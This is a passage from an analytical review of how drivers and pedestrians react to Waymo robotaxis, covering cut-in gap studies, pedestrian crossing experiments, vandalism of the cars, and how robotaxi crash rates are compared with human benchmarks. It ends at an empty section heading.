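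Studies repeatedly find large differences between drivers. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of simulator participants changed their driving significantly, but not in the same way. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that drivers spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps when automated trucks were more common, down from 28.5%, but lasting differences between drivers were larger than any effect of the experiment.

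Recordings from real traffic are also inconclusive. Reddy and colleagues review two studies that used the same Waymo data and reached opposite conclusions about whether people leave a shorter or longer time gap behind Waymo's cars. *Beyond behavioural change* looks for reasons other than a change in how people drive that could explain shorter gaps. Rahmani and colleagues mention several, including biases in the data an automated car collects about its surroundings, differences between the drivers who happen to be behind it, and the way the car itself drives.

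### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

The same problems affect the largest study of cut-ins, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026). The researchers searched 25,906 short recordings that Waymo's cars made on highways and other main roads. They found 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo car, and 3,172 in which a human driver moved in just ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby.

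When a car cut in, the median gap between its rear bumper and the front of the car behind was 7.58 meters for the Waymo and 9.57 meters for human-driven vehicles. The distributions overlap heavily. If one cut-in were drawn at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

The Waymo was usually traveling faster, so the gaps differ more in time than in distance. At roughly typical speeds, the median gap is 0.6 seconds for the Waymo and about 1 second for the human-driven vehicles. To check whether speed explained the result, Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 meters for the Waymo and 9.25 meters for the human-driven vehicles, almost the same difference as before.

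The shortest gaps show the opposite pattern:

| Gap on entering the lane | In front of the Waymo | In front of human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Whether this mix is more or less dangerous for the Waymo depends on how quickly danger rises as the gap shrinks. Suppose that cut-ins at 10 meters or more are harmless. Compared with the human-driven vehicles, the Waymo has a share of cut-ins at 5 to 10 meters that is 21.5 percentage points higher, and a share under 5 meters that is 5.3 points lower. If a gap under 5 meters is more than about four times as dangerous as one of 5 to 10 meters, the average cut-in is less dangerous for the Waymo than for the human-driven vehicles, even though the Waymo's median gap is shorter.

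This does not measure how often drivers cut in. The human-driven vehicles received 4.5 times as many cut-ins in total, which Alhuraish and colleagues attribute partly to the longer gap the Waymo keeps ahead of itself. But each recording contains one Waymo and may contain many other vehicles. If a typical recording had ten human-driven vehicles within range, each would have received fewer than half as many cut-ins as the Waymo. Without the number of human-driven vehicles, nobody can calculate the rate per vehicle, which a safety estimate needs.

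### Other explanations for the shorter gaps

The recordings do not show whether the drivers who cut in had recognized the Waymo. They probably could have, because its sensors are conspicuous. But there was no unmarked car driving the same way for comparison, so the shorter gaps could be a reaction to seeing an automated car, a response to how it drove, or both.

The relative speeds point toward the Waymo's conduct as the explanation. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the other car was traveling at least as fast as the Waymo, so the two were not getting closer. (One passage in the paper reverses this, but the reported median has the other car 6.9 km/h faster.) At that difference, the gap would grow by 1.9 meters every second. Alhuraish and colleagues nevertheless call the difference a higher "closing speed" and interpret it as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to make room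 for them.

A simpler explanation is that many of these drivers were overtaking. A driver who has just passed a slower car can safely pull in close ahead of it, because the gap is already growing. If the Waymo keeps to the speed limit while others exceed it, more drivers will overtake it and pull in close, whether or not they know that software is driving. Matching cases on the speed of the car behind doesn't remove this effect, because the cars cutting in can still differ in speed.

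The space a Waymo leaves ahead of it could also affect how closely drivers cut in. When human drivers follow closely, anyone changing lanes in front of them must squeeze into a very short gap or wait, which might explain why gaps under 5 meters were more common in front of human-driven vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the Waymo's following distance from that of drivers' intentions.

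Some of the measurements are also doubtful. The paper defines minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the whole lane change. Because the lane change includes the moment of entry, the minimum distance cannot exceed the entry gap. Yet the Waymo's median minimum distance is 12.10 meters and its median entry gap is 7.58, and the figures for human-driven vehicles have the same contradiction. The software may have measured from the centers of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length, but the paper doesn't say so. When measured by minimum distance, the difference between the two groups shrinks from 2 meters to 1.1.

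The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the search's 0.5-second minimum, while the example described in the paper as representative took 2.5 seconds, so some of the detected events may not be complete lane changes. Until someone checks a sample against video or maps, the 2-meter difference is best treated as preliminary.

### Exploitation and reasonable trust

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for why drivers might accept shorter gaps when they recognize a Waymo. Some drivers may exploit the car deliberately, forcing their way in because they know it won't speed up to block them. Others may judge the risk to be lower, perhaps without thinking about it, because the car brakes smoothly and reliably. Both kinds of driver could accept a gap of the same length.

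The difference matters for the failure rate. If a driver rightly trusts the automated car's brakes, a 7-meter gap in front of it may be no more dangerous than a 9-meter gap in front of a distracted person. In the bias formula, the share of short gaps rises, but h(b) is low for those gaps. Counting every short gap as a near miss would then exaggerate the harm.

In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h, compared with 1.42 km/h for human-driven vehicles. The Waymo's deceleration averaged about 0.3 meters per second squared, which a driver could achieve by easing off the accelerator, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe it as active braking that restores a safe distance. The typical cut-in hardly tested the software, so any effect on crashes would have to come from rarer and more abrupt cases.

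A driver who has learned that one company's cars always brake in time may wrongly assume the same of another company's cars, which have worse software. Drivers would then leave the second company's cars less room than those cars' own driving had encouraged, and the company's crash record would partly reflect its competitor's reputation. A driver who deliberately exploits robotaxis might adjust to the difference sooner, since he is watching for the car to give way.

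### After Waymo's cars became more assertive

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article (Bindley, 2025), describes Waymo's shift to "confidently assertive" driving. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had been known for waiting when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. By late 2025, Bindley reports, one had set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and another had begun to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian was out of its way. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company needed more assertive cars to expand in such a busy city.

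The change has not removed every sign of hesitation. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes the cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles. This is anecdotal, but it suggests why some drivers may not have noticed a change, or may be unsure what to expect.

A car's assertiveness affects who goes first. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 New York drivers met automated cars at an intersection, each with one of three driving styles. By the published trial counts, participants went first in 76% of encounters with a car that always yielded, 58% with one that imitated human drivers, and 5% with one that never yielded. Much of this difference comes from how the cars were programmed. But participants let the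 car that always yielded go first about a quarter of the time, so many of them either did not know that it would give way or did not use the opportunity.

On real streets, drivers and automated cars influence each other. People learn that they can cut in front of cautious cars, and the resulting disruption gives the company a reason to make its cars more assertive. If the Delft results hold there, drivers who notice the new style will leave the cars more room. Alhuraish and colleagues instead recommend an extra 2 meters of buffer when another car might cut in, but a longer gap could lead to more cut-ins.

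Their recordings come from a dataset described in 2021, four years before Bindley's article. The drivers were responding to an earlier version of Waymo's software, when far fewer people had encountered its cars, so the gaps they accepted may not reflect how people treat the cars today.

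## Pedestrians who test, block or attack driverless cars

In the driving experiments, people seemed to respond more to what they expected an automated car to do than to automation itself. Pedestrians make the same kind of judgment but risk more if they are wrong. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that pedestrians would stop giving way to cars once software drove them. If he is right, people will step out in front of recognizable robotaxis much more often than they do in front of human drivers.

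### The crosswalk game

Millard-Ball's model is based on chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can yield or keep going. The payoffs below are invented and measured in seconds, so a crash is counted as the longest delay someone would accept to avoid it.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
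|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −10 | Pedestrian −1,000,000, car −100,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −10, car −10 | Pedestrian −10, car 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. To choose, the pedestrian has to estimate p, the probability that the car will keep going. Crossing costs her p × 1,000,000 seconds on average and waiting costs 10, so she should cross only if

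p < 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000

With human drivers, p is rarely that low, because any of them might be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball writes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of his argument, that on most streets pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way. But if a car is certain to yield, p is zero and only the left column of the table matters. A pedestrian then loses 10 seconds by waiting and nothing by crossing, so crossing is always the better choice, however terrible a crash would be.

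The prediction requires pedestrians to recognize the car, believe that it always yields, and accept whatever risk remains. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expected people to stay careful at first, because they couldn't tell which cars had human drivers. Suppose human drivers fail to yield 1 time in 1,000 and automated cars never do. If the two kinds look alike, automated cars must make up more than 99% of traffic before the chance that an oncoming car fails to yield drops below 1 in 100,000. If pedestrians can pick out the automated cars, crossing is worthwhile in front of even the first one on the road. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he had wanted to step in front of an automated car himself but always saw them "a bit too late".

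Even a car programmed to always yield needs room to stop, and Millard-Ball limits his prediction to places where cars have enough braking distance. At 25 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 7 meters per second squared needs about 14.5 meters to stop. If someone steps out 10 meters ahead, the car will be going about 18 mph when it reaches them.

The effect on a safety record therefore depends on how far ahead of the car the extra pedestrians step out. If recognizing the car as driverless mostly leads more people to cross 30 meters ahead of it, the car brakes more often but injures hardly anyone. If it also leads more people to cross 10 meters ahead, injuries rise even though the software hasn't changed.

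### A vehicle that sometimes keeps going

A vehicle that stops for everyone may make no progress through a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a remedy with 27 volunteers at the University of Lincoln in England. Each volunteer crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle that did not always give way.

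The vehicle's software divides both paths into short steps. At each step, the vehicle and the pedestrian choose to go slow or fast without knowing what the other will choose. Going slow loses time, but arriving at the meeting point together is far worse. The software works backward from the meeting point to calculate how likely each side should be to slow down at every distance. The chance that the vehicle has slowed rises as the two get closer but never reaches 100%, so pedestrians still have a reason to wait. In the invented table above, any chance greater than 1 in 100,000 that the vehicle won't slow down would be reason enough.

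Soni and Fox told participants that the vehicle, like a human driver, would either let them pass or try to pass first. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. Everyone knew the vehicle was automated, so recognition alone did not make people insist on crossing. But the experiment did not include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it does not show how much the risk that the vehicle would not yield deterred them.

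It was also very safe. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 meters per second, and participants had to take such small steps that they walked at less than a third of their normal pace. A researcher on board held down a switch and could cut the power by letting go. The model fitted participants' behavior best with the value of avoiding a collision set at just 3 seconds. By the rule for the crosswalk game, someone with that value would accept a one-in-three risk of collision to save one second. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the researcher to step in, or were reacting to the discomfort of a near miss rather than to the danger of a crash.

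The researcher made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. In each case, the participant admitted deliberately testing the person at the switch and said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They relied on a human backup rather than software, but their reasoning was the same as Millard-Ball described. If people on real streets do the same to a robotaxi, the car's log will record a near miss that the pedestrian deliberately provoked.

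### Crossing in front of a car with no visible driver

In *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), Stanford University researchers studied ordinary encounters between a seemingly driverless car and people who had not signed up for an experiment. The driver hid in a costume shaped like a car seat and steered from the bottom of the wheel. The car, a Volkswagen e-Golf, carried fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". The team filmed 49 people at a crosswalk by the exit of a campus parking lot and 18, mainly cyclists, at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people they interviewed afterward, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed the car was driving itself.

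Only 2 of the 67 clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly started moving again as people were about to cross. Several others paused or slowed down when this happened. The car looked the same on both days, so the extra hesitation was probably a reaction to how it was driven.

The study is weak evidence for the crosswalk game, even though nearly everyone crossed. Pedestrians had the right of way at the parking lot exit and drivers had to stop there, so most people would probably have crossed in front of a human driver too. The researchers did not film the same car with its driver visible for comparison. The sample was also so small that the true share of people who would avoid the car could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

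People forgave the car for driving badly. Only one person seemed upset when it crept forward, and that person told the interviewer that the same behavior from a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction". If such forgiveness is common, public complaints will understate how often automated cars drive badly.

*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar study on a campus road at the University of Waterloo in Canada. A Lincoln sedan fitted with sensors, with its driver hidden by dark window tint, stopped for pedestrians at a crosswalk. On half its passes, it also displayed lights meant to show what it was about to do. Of the 166 pedestrians who crossed its path, only 45 (27%) looked directly at it. People walking in groups mostly did not check the traffic if someone else was already in the crosswalk.

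The table below covers the 45 who looked.

| Reaction after looking | No lights | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitated before crossing | 4 | 3 |
| Let the car go first | 2 | 3 |
| Jogged across | 1 | 4 |
| Stopped after crossing to take photos | 0 | 4 |
| No change | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

Among those who looked, 17 hesitated, gave way or hurried, and Chen and colleagues do not describe anyone taking advantage of the car. But people also hesitate and jog in front of ordinary cars, and this study had no ordinary car for comparison either. The study is more useful for showing how few people looked. A pedestrian who follows the person in front without glancing at the traffic can hardly react to a car being automated. At a busy crosswalk, recognizing a driverless car may therefore change behavior in only a minority of encounters, whether it makes people more or less cautious.

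### Rides, repetition and trust

If pedestrians learn that automated cars reliably stop, they may grow bolder. Chen and colleagues tested this on a closed track using a car that actually drove itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. As the car approached at 40 km/h, participants stood back from the lane and signaled with one arm whether they would cross. The nine who had first ridden in the car were willing to cross in front of it at significantly shorter distances than the ten who had not.

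Some of the riders also thought a solid amber light meant that the car had seen them and would stop. It meant that the car would not stop, so the mistake could be fatal on a real street.

Simply repeating the encounter had no such effect. Seventeen participants completed a second run of six trials, and their choices hardly changed. Passengers may have learned something different because they see the car steer and brake for itself, while someone at the roadside sees it pass or stop a few times. But the groups were tiny, and the test of the riders seems to have the same weakness as the Maryland study, which treated related observations as independent.

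*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) had people repeat an interaction many more times, in real traffic. The researchers took 33 people to a crosswalk without traffic lights in a part of China where commercial robotaxis operate, and asked each to cross as many times as they safely could in 20 minutes. The company Pony AI supplied an additional robotaxi that drove back and forth across the site. Its safety driver never had to intervene, and a light on the roof showed that the car was in automated mode. Participants rated their trust in automated cars before and after.

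Chang and colleagues conclude that trust rose, but their model supports a narrower claim, that the change depended on how safe a person felt crossing in front of automated cars. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of felt safety was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the experiment and 0.82 points more after it. The model's separate term for before versus after was not significant (p = 0.2). Participants rated their felt safety after crossing, so a good experience with the robotaxis could have raised both that rating and their later trust score.

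Trust was also higher among people who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, and among those who rarely gave way to vehicles. Chang and colleagues think these people saw more evidence that the cars would stop because they gave the cars more occasions to do so. If this explanation is right, the pedestrians who gain confidence fastest will be the most careless ones, who are also most likely to step out too close for a car to stop. The study does not test this explanation directly. A drone recorded everyone's movements, but the paper reports only trust, not whether anyone crossed more boldly by the end of the 20 minutes.

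### Cautious in some studies, bold in others

Studies that directly compare automated and human-driven cars disagree about which ones pedestrians are more cautious around. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, summarizes two of them. In a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles, France, by Dommes and colleagues (2021), 60 people set off later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars. In a 2022 Australian survey of 493 people, respondents said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one, and rated the danger lower.

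People risk nothing by saying they would step out in front of a driverless car, so the survey probably exaggerates how bold they would be. But it does show that many people already hold the belief that the crosswalk game depends on.

The French participants were cautious in some situations, but they tended to accept shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane. A yielding robotaxi could therefore lead a pedestrian to step into the path of a human driver. If that driver hit the pedestrian, the crash would probably not appear in the robotaxi's record, like a crash caused by a driver staring at a marked car.

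Pedestrians' reactions to automated cars may also vary by location. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) compared virtual-reality sessions in which every car was automated with sessions in which every car had a human driver. High-urgency encounters were more common in the automated sessions in Newcastle, England, but the two kinds of session did not differ significantly in Toronto. A correction for pedestrians' reactions that was calculated in one city could therefore be wrong in another.

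None of these studies found anything close to the free-for-all that Millard-Ball described. But most ran before their participants had everyday experience with robotaxis, and in several, people had no reason to be sure that the car would stop. His prediction is about people who have learned to expect driverless cars to stop, and researchers have not yet measured how such people cross in front of marked and unmarked cars.

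### Blocking and attacking the cars

On July 4, 2026, Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during the city's fireworks celebrations. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had blocked key streets and brought traffic "to a standstill". This resembles the gridlock that Millard-Ball predicted, but Lurie describes cars that could not cope with heavy traffic and crowds, rather than pedestrians who took advantage of the cars.

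Other people stop the cars on purpose. Some researchers call this *griefing*, a term for harassment in online games. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes examples, from playful to aggressive, that researchers saw on the road while using a car with a hidden driver. Until then, Uber and Waymo had mentioned vandalism of their cars only in anecdotes. Because the research car had a human driver, people were reacting to its driverless appearance or to how it was driven, not to faulty software. The examples show that such behavior happens but not how often.

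Police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo had been testing its cars for a couple of years, recorded more than 20 incidents, according to Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. People threw rocks at the cars, swerved toward them and punctured a tire, and one person pointed a gun.

In Denver, one man appears to have attacked Waymo's cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. He stops his Toyota in front of a car, sets out traffic cones and throws eggs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cones work because Waymo's software treats them as marking an area the car must not enter. Human drivers also obey cones, but most would drive around a few that they had just seen a stranger put down.

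His motive is unknown. His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo, so he may object to a business rival more than to AI. He must recognize the cars to single them out, but an easily recognized fleet of cheap taxis with human drivers might have made him just as angry.

Attacks are more serious when someone is inside. Barmann recounts how Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo late one night in May 2026 when two people began to smash it. For about 10 minutes, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, and he feared for his life. A human driver might have reversed, or edged forward until the attackers moved. An automated car that will not drive toward people is safe for the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's game to cross in front of, but it is also easy for attackers to trap with a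 passenger inside.

### Which records the attacks enter

Some attacks count as crashes. If a driver swerves at a robotaxi and damages it, the company must report the collision under the federal order, but there is normally nothing to report if the driver misses, although the danger was nearly the same. Smashing the windshield of a stationary car is harder to classify. Counting it as a crash adds damage to the fleet's record that better driving could hardly have prevented, which makes the comparison with human drivers unfair to the fleet unless the human benchmark also includes vandalism of ordinary cars.

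Other attacks become police matters. San Francisco police classed the attack on Watson's car as "malicious mischief". *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 on suspicion of attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, and that he faced possible vandalism charges. A safety analyst can't learn from either label whether a passenger was in the car or how long it stood there.

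Many attacks never appear in public records. Waymo counted at least 30 eggings in Denver, but Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) says that the company reported only seven of them to the police. Police files would therefore miss more than three-quarters of them. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that prosecutors doubted the seven were crimes, because the eggs had done no damage. Waymo disagrees, since it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

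Waymo's cars film their surroundings, but the company refused Watson's request for footage of the attack. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. A passenger's account of a serious safety failure can therefore stay unverified because the company does not want to press charges.

None of these accounts gives a rate per mile or per trip. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, but dividing the Chandler or Denver count by that total would not give a meaningful rate, because each count covers a single city over a limited period. A usable rate would need the local mileage and a count that included unreported attacks.

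Even that rate could be misleading, because a few people can commit most of the attacks. If 30 different people had each egged one car, chance would typically move the next period's total by about 5 or 6, the square root of 30. If one man had egged all 30, the total could fall to zero if the police stopped him, or double if someone imitated him. In a similar case in San Francisco in 2025, police arrested one man over four incidents of vandalism. A sudden rise or fall in attacks is therefore weak evidence about a fleet's software.

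An evaluator can learn more by separating how often attacks happen from what the system does during one. The harm per mile is

attacks per mile × average harm per attack

The first factor depends mostly on the public, though a car that freezes when it detects a cone may attract people who enjoy making it stop. The second depends on the system, including its remote staff. Watson's 10 minutes are evidence about the second factor, and they would be just as troubling if nobody had ever attacked another robotaxi. A company could measure this factor without waiting for more attacks by having actors surround a car on a closed course and timing how long the system takes to get the passenger out of danger.

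## What robotaxi crash records can and cannot show

None of the experiments on drivers and pedestrians counted crashes. Robotaxi companies do record them, and Waymo's records are the most complete. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In its previous release, which covered driving through March 2026, the figures were 0.71 and 3.91. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) refers to crashes with serious injuries. The newest release lists 3 of these, compared with an expected 58.

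If people are more careful around a car they recognize as a robotaxi, their caution accounts for some of that 82%, but if they take advantage of the car, the software is better than the figure suggests.

### How Waymo calculates the rate

Companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA under the federal order, and Waymo takes its counts from those reports. It counts a crash if anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who caused it. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, or in which the car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. It divides the count by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't volunteer this mileage, so nobody can calculate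 a comparable rate for them.

To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It divides by the miles people drove there, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It then scales the result up because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the benchmark rises by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower rather than 82%.

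Both rates count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles crashed, so the vehicle rate is one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone outside the fleet has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with one crash per 200 miles.

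Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids a legal judgment about each one, but the count then includes every effect of other road users' reactions to the robotaxi. If a driver hits a stationary robotaxi because she was filming it, the fleet's crash rate goes up. Third-party insurance claims are less affected, since they should mostly exclude cases where someone else ran into the robotaxi. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer such claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Reactions can still affect these figures, since a wary driver can prevent a crash that would have been the robotaxi's fault.

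### A second estimate from the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, adjusted for missing reports by reducing the automated count instead of scaling up the human one. As in Teoh and Kidd's 2017 study, they read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, including some they were unsure about.

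Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that comes to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 0.28, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. That reduction is almost exactly the one Waymo reports, although the underlying rates here are less than half as high as Waymo's. The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they fit the federal records of police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered clearly reportable and 16% of the others.

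The two benchmarks agree much less in individual cities. For the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. The correction for missing reports explains a factor of about 1.5 in this fivefold gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. The choice of benchmark can therefore change a local result by more than the reactions in the driving experiments plausibly could.

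### Which crashes fell, and who could have caused them

Waymo also breaks its injury crashes down by type. The table lists the six types that are most common in the human benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
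| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Most single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, involve no other road user, so other people's reactions can hardly explain why Waymo has so few. Some of the cars drive empty, which explains part of the lower injury count, since nobody inside can get hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes with a deployed airbag, compared with the 54 expected from the benchmark. A simpler explanation is that the software doesn't get drunk or distracted.

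At an intersection, either driver can cause or prevent a crash. Some of the 96% fall could therefore be due to other drivers' caution around robotaxis, and crash counts alone cannot show how much.

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the benchmark's. Waymo's table combines crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. Teoh and colleagues separate the two for two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no real difference.

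For injury crashes, the fall in hits from behind could be smaller still. In a two-vehicle front-to-rear crash, one vehicle strikes the other, so about half of the expected 169 crashes, or 84.5, should be hits from behind. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide in the same proportions as the 15 that Teoh and colleagues found, about 76 of them were hits from behind. That would be only 10% below the benchmark, while crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead would be down by 86%. Fifteen crashes are too few to make this split reliable, but it suggests that Waymo's own braking accounts for most of the 48% reduction.

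An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Injury crashes fell by a statistically significant amount for six of the study's 11 crash types, including a 96% fall at intersections, but not for front-to-rear crashes. No type showed a statistically significant increase.

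### Explanations for the struck-from-behind figures

A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has much less control over the car behind. If Waymo's cars drove like everyone else's and nobody reacted to them, other drivers would hit them from behind about as often as they hit each other. So if the 40% fall is real, it needs an explanation.

One possibility is that drivers who recognize a robotaxi are more cautious around it, following at a greater distance or watching it more closely. In Maryland, the marked car drew passing drivers' eyes away from the road ahead, but a driver directly behind a robotaxi can watch it while still facing the road ahead. Nobody has tested whether this caution prevents crashes.

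The way an automated car drives could raise or lower the rate at which other drivers rear-end it. If it slows gently and early, the driver behind has more time to react, but if it stops where no human would, the driver behind may not expect it. Early test cars seem to have stopped unexpectedly. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analyzed crashes between September 2014 and March 2017. It found that conventional vehicles rear-ended automated ones about twice as often as minor rear-end crashes happen among conventional cars. California required companies to report crashes with any damage, which probably accounts for some of the difference. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of 12 early crashes, found the automated car at fault in only one. It attributed most of the others to drivers who expected the automated car to behave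 differently than it did.

These causes are hard to tell apart in individual reports. In an *NHTSA SGO crash report* from November 2025 (SGO refers to the federal Standing General Order), a Waymo in Phoenix stopped for a pedestrian who had begun to cross, and a car hit it from behind. A less attentive human might have driven on, avoiding the rear-end crash but endangering the pedestrian. In a December 2025 report, a Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a red light when the car stopped behind it moved forward and hit it. A human-driven car would have been stopped in the same place. Neither report records whether the driver behind had recognized the Waymo or where that driver was looking.

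Reporting rules tend to make struck-from-behind crashes look more common for robotaxis, because companies report light bumps that human drivers often don't. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues' screening removes most such bumps, but Waymo's injury count can still include minor complaints of pain that human drivers would never have reported.

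The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when an amendment to the federal order introduced damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, according to Waymo's (2025) release notes. Reported minor crashes may therefore fall after that date because fewer of them have to be reported. Companies must still report crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, so those figures are easier to compare across the change.

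Road speed also affects which crashes are reported. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more on slow streets, where a hit from behind does less damage, fewer of those hits will be serious enough to report. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no data on miles driven at each speed limit.

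Finally, many robotaxis have nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. When a car rear-ends an empty robotaxi, only the people in the rear car can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much empty cars with automated driving systems (ADS) affect injury figures across companies. Among the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was injured in 13.8% of those with an empty automated car and 43.8% of those with an occupied one. For human drivers, the share was 65.6%. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in this share between driverless and human crashes.

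Empty cars mean fewer people can be injured, which benefits a city as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic, but this doesn't show how well the software drives. Waymo replies that crashes with a deployed airbag, which are counted whether or not the car has passengers, also fell by 82%. Among these crashes, front-to-rear ones fell by 41%, half the overall fall, even though the count doesn't depend on injuries.

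### Estimating exposure from the cars that get hit

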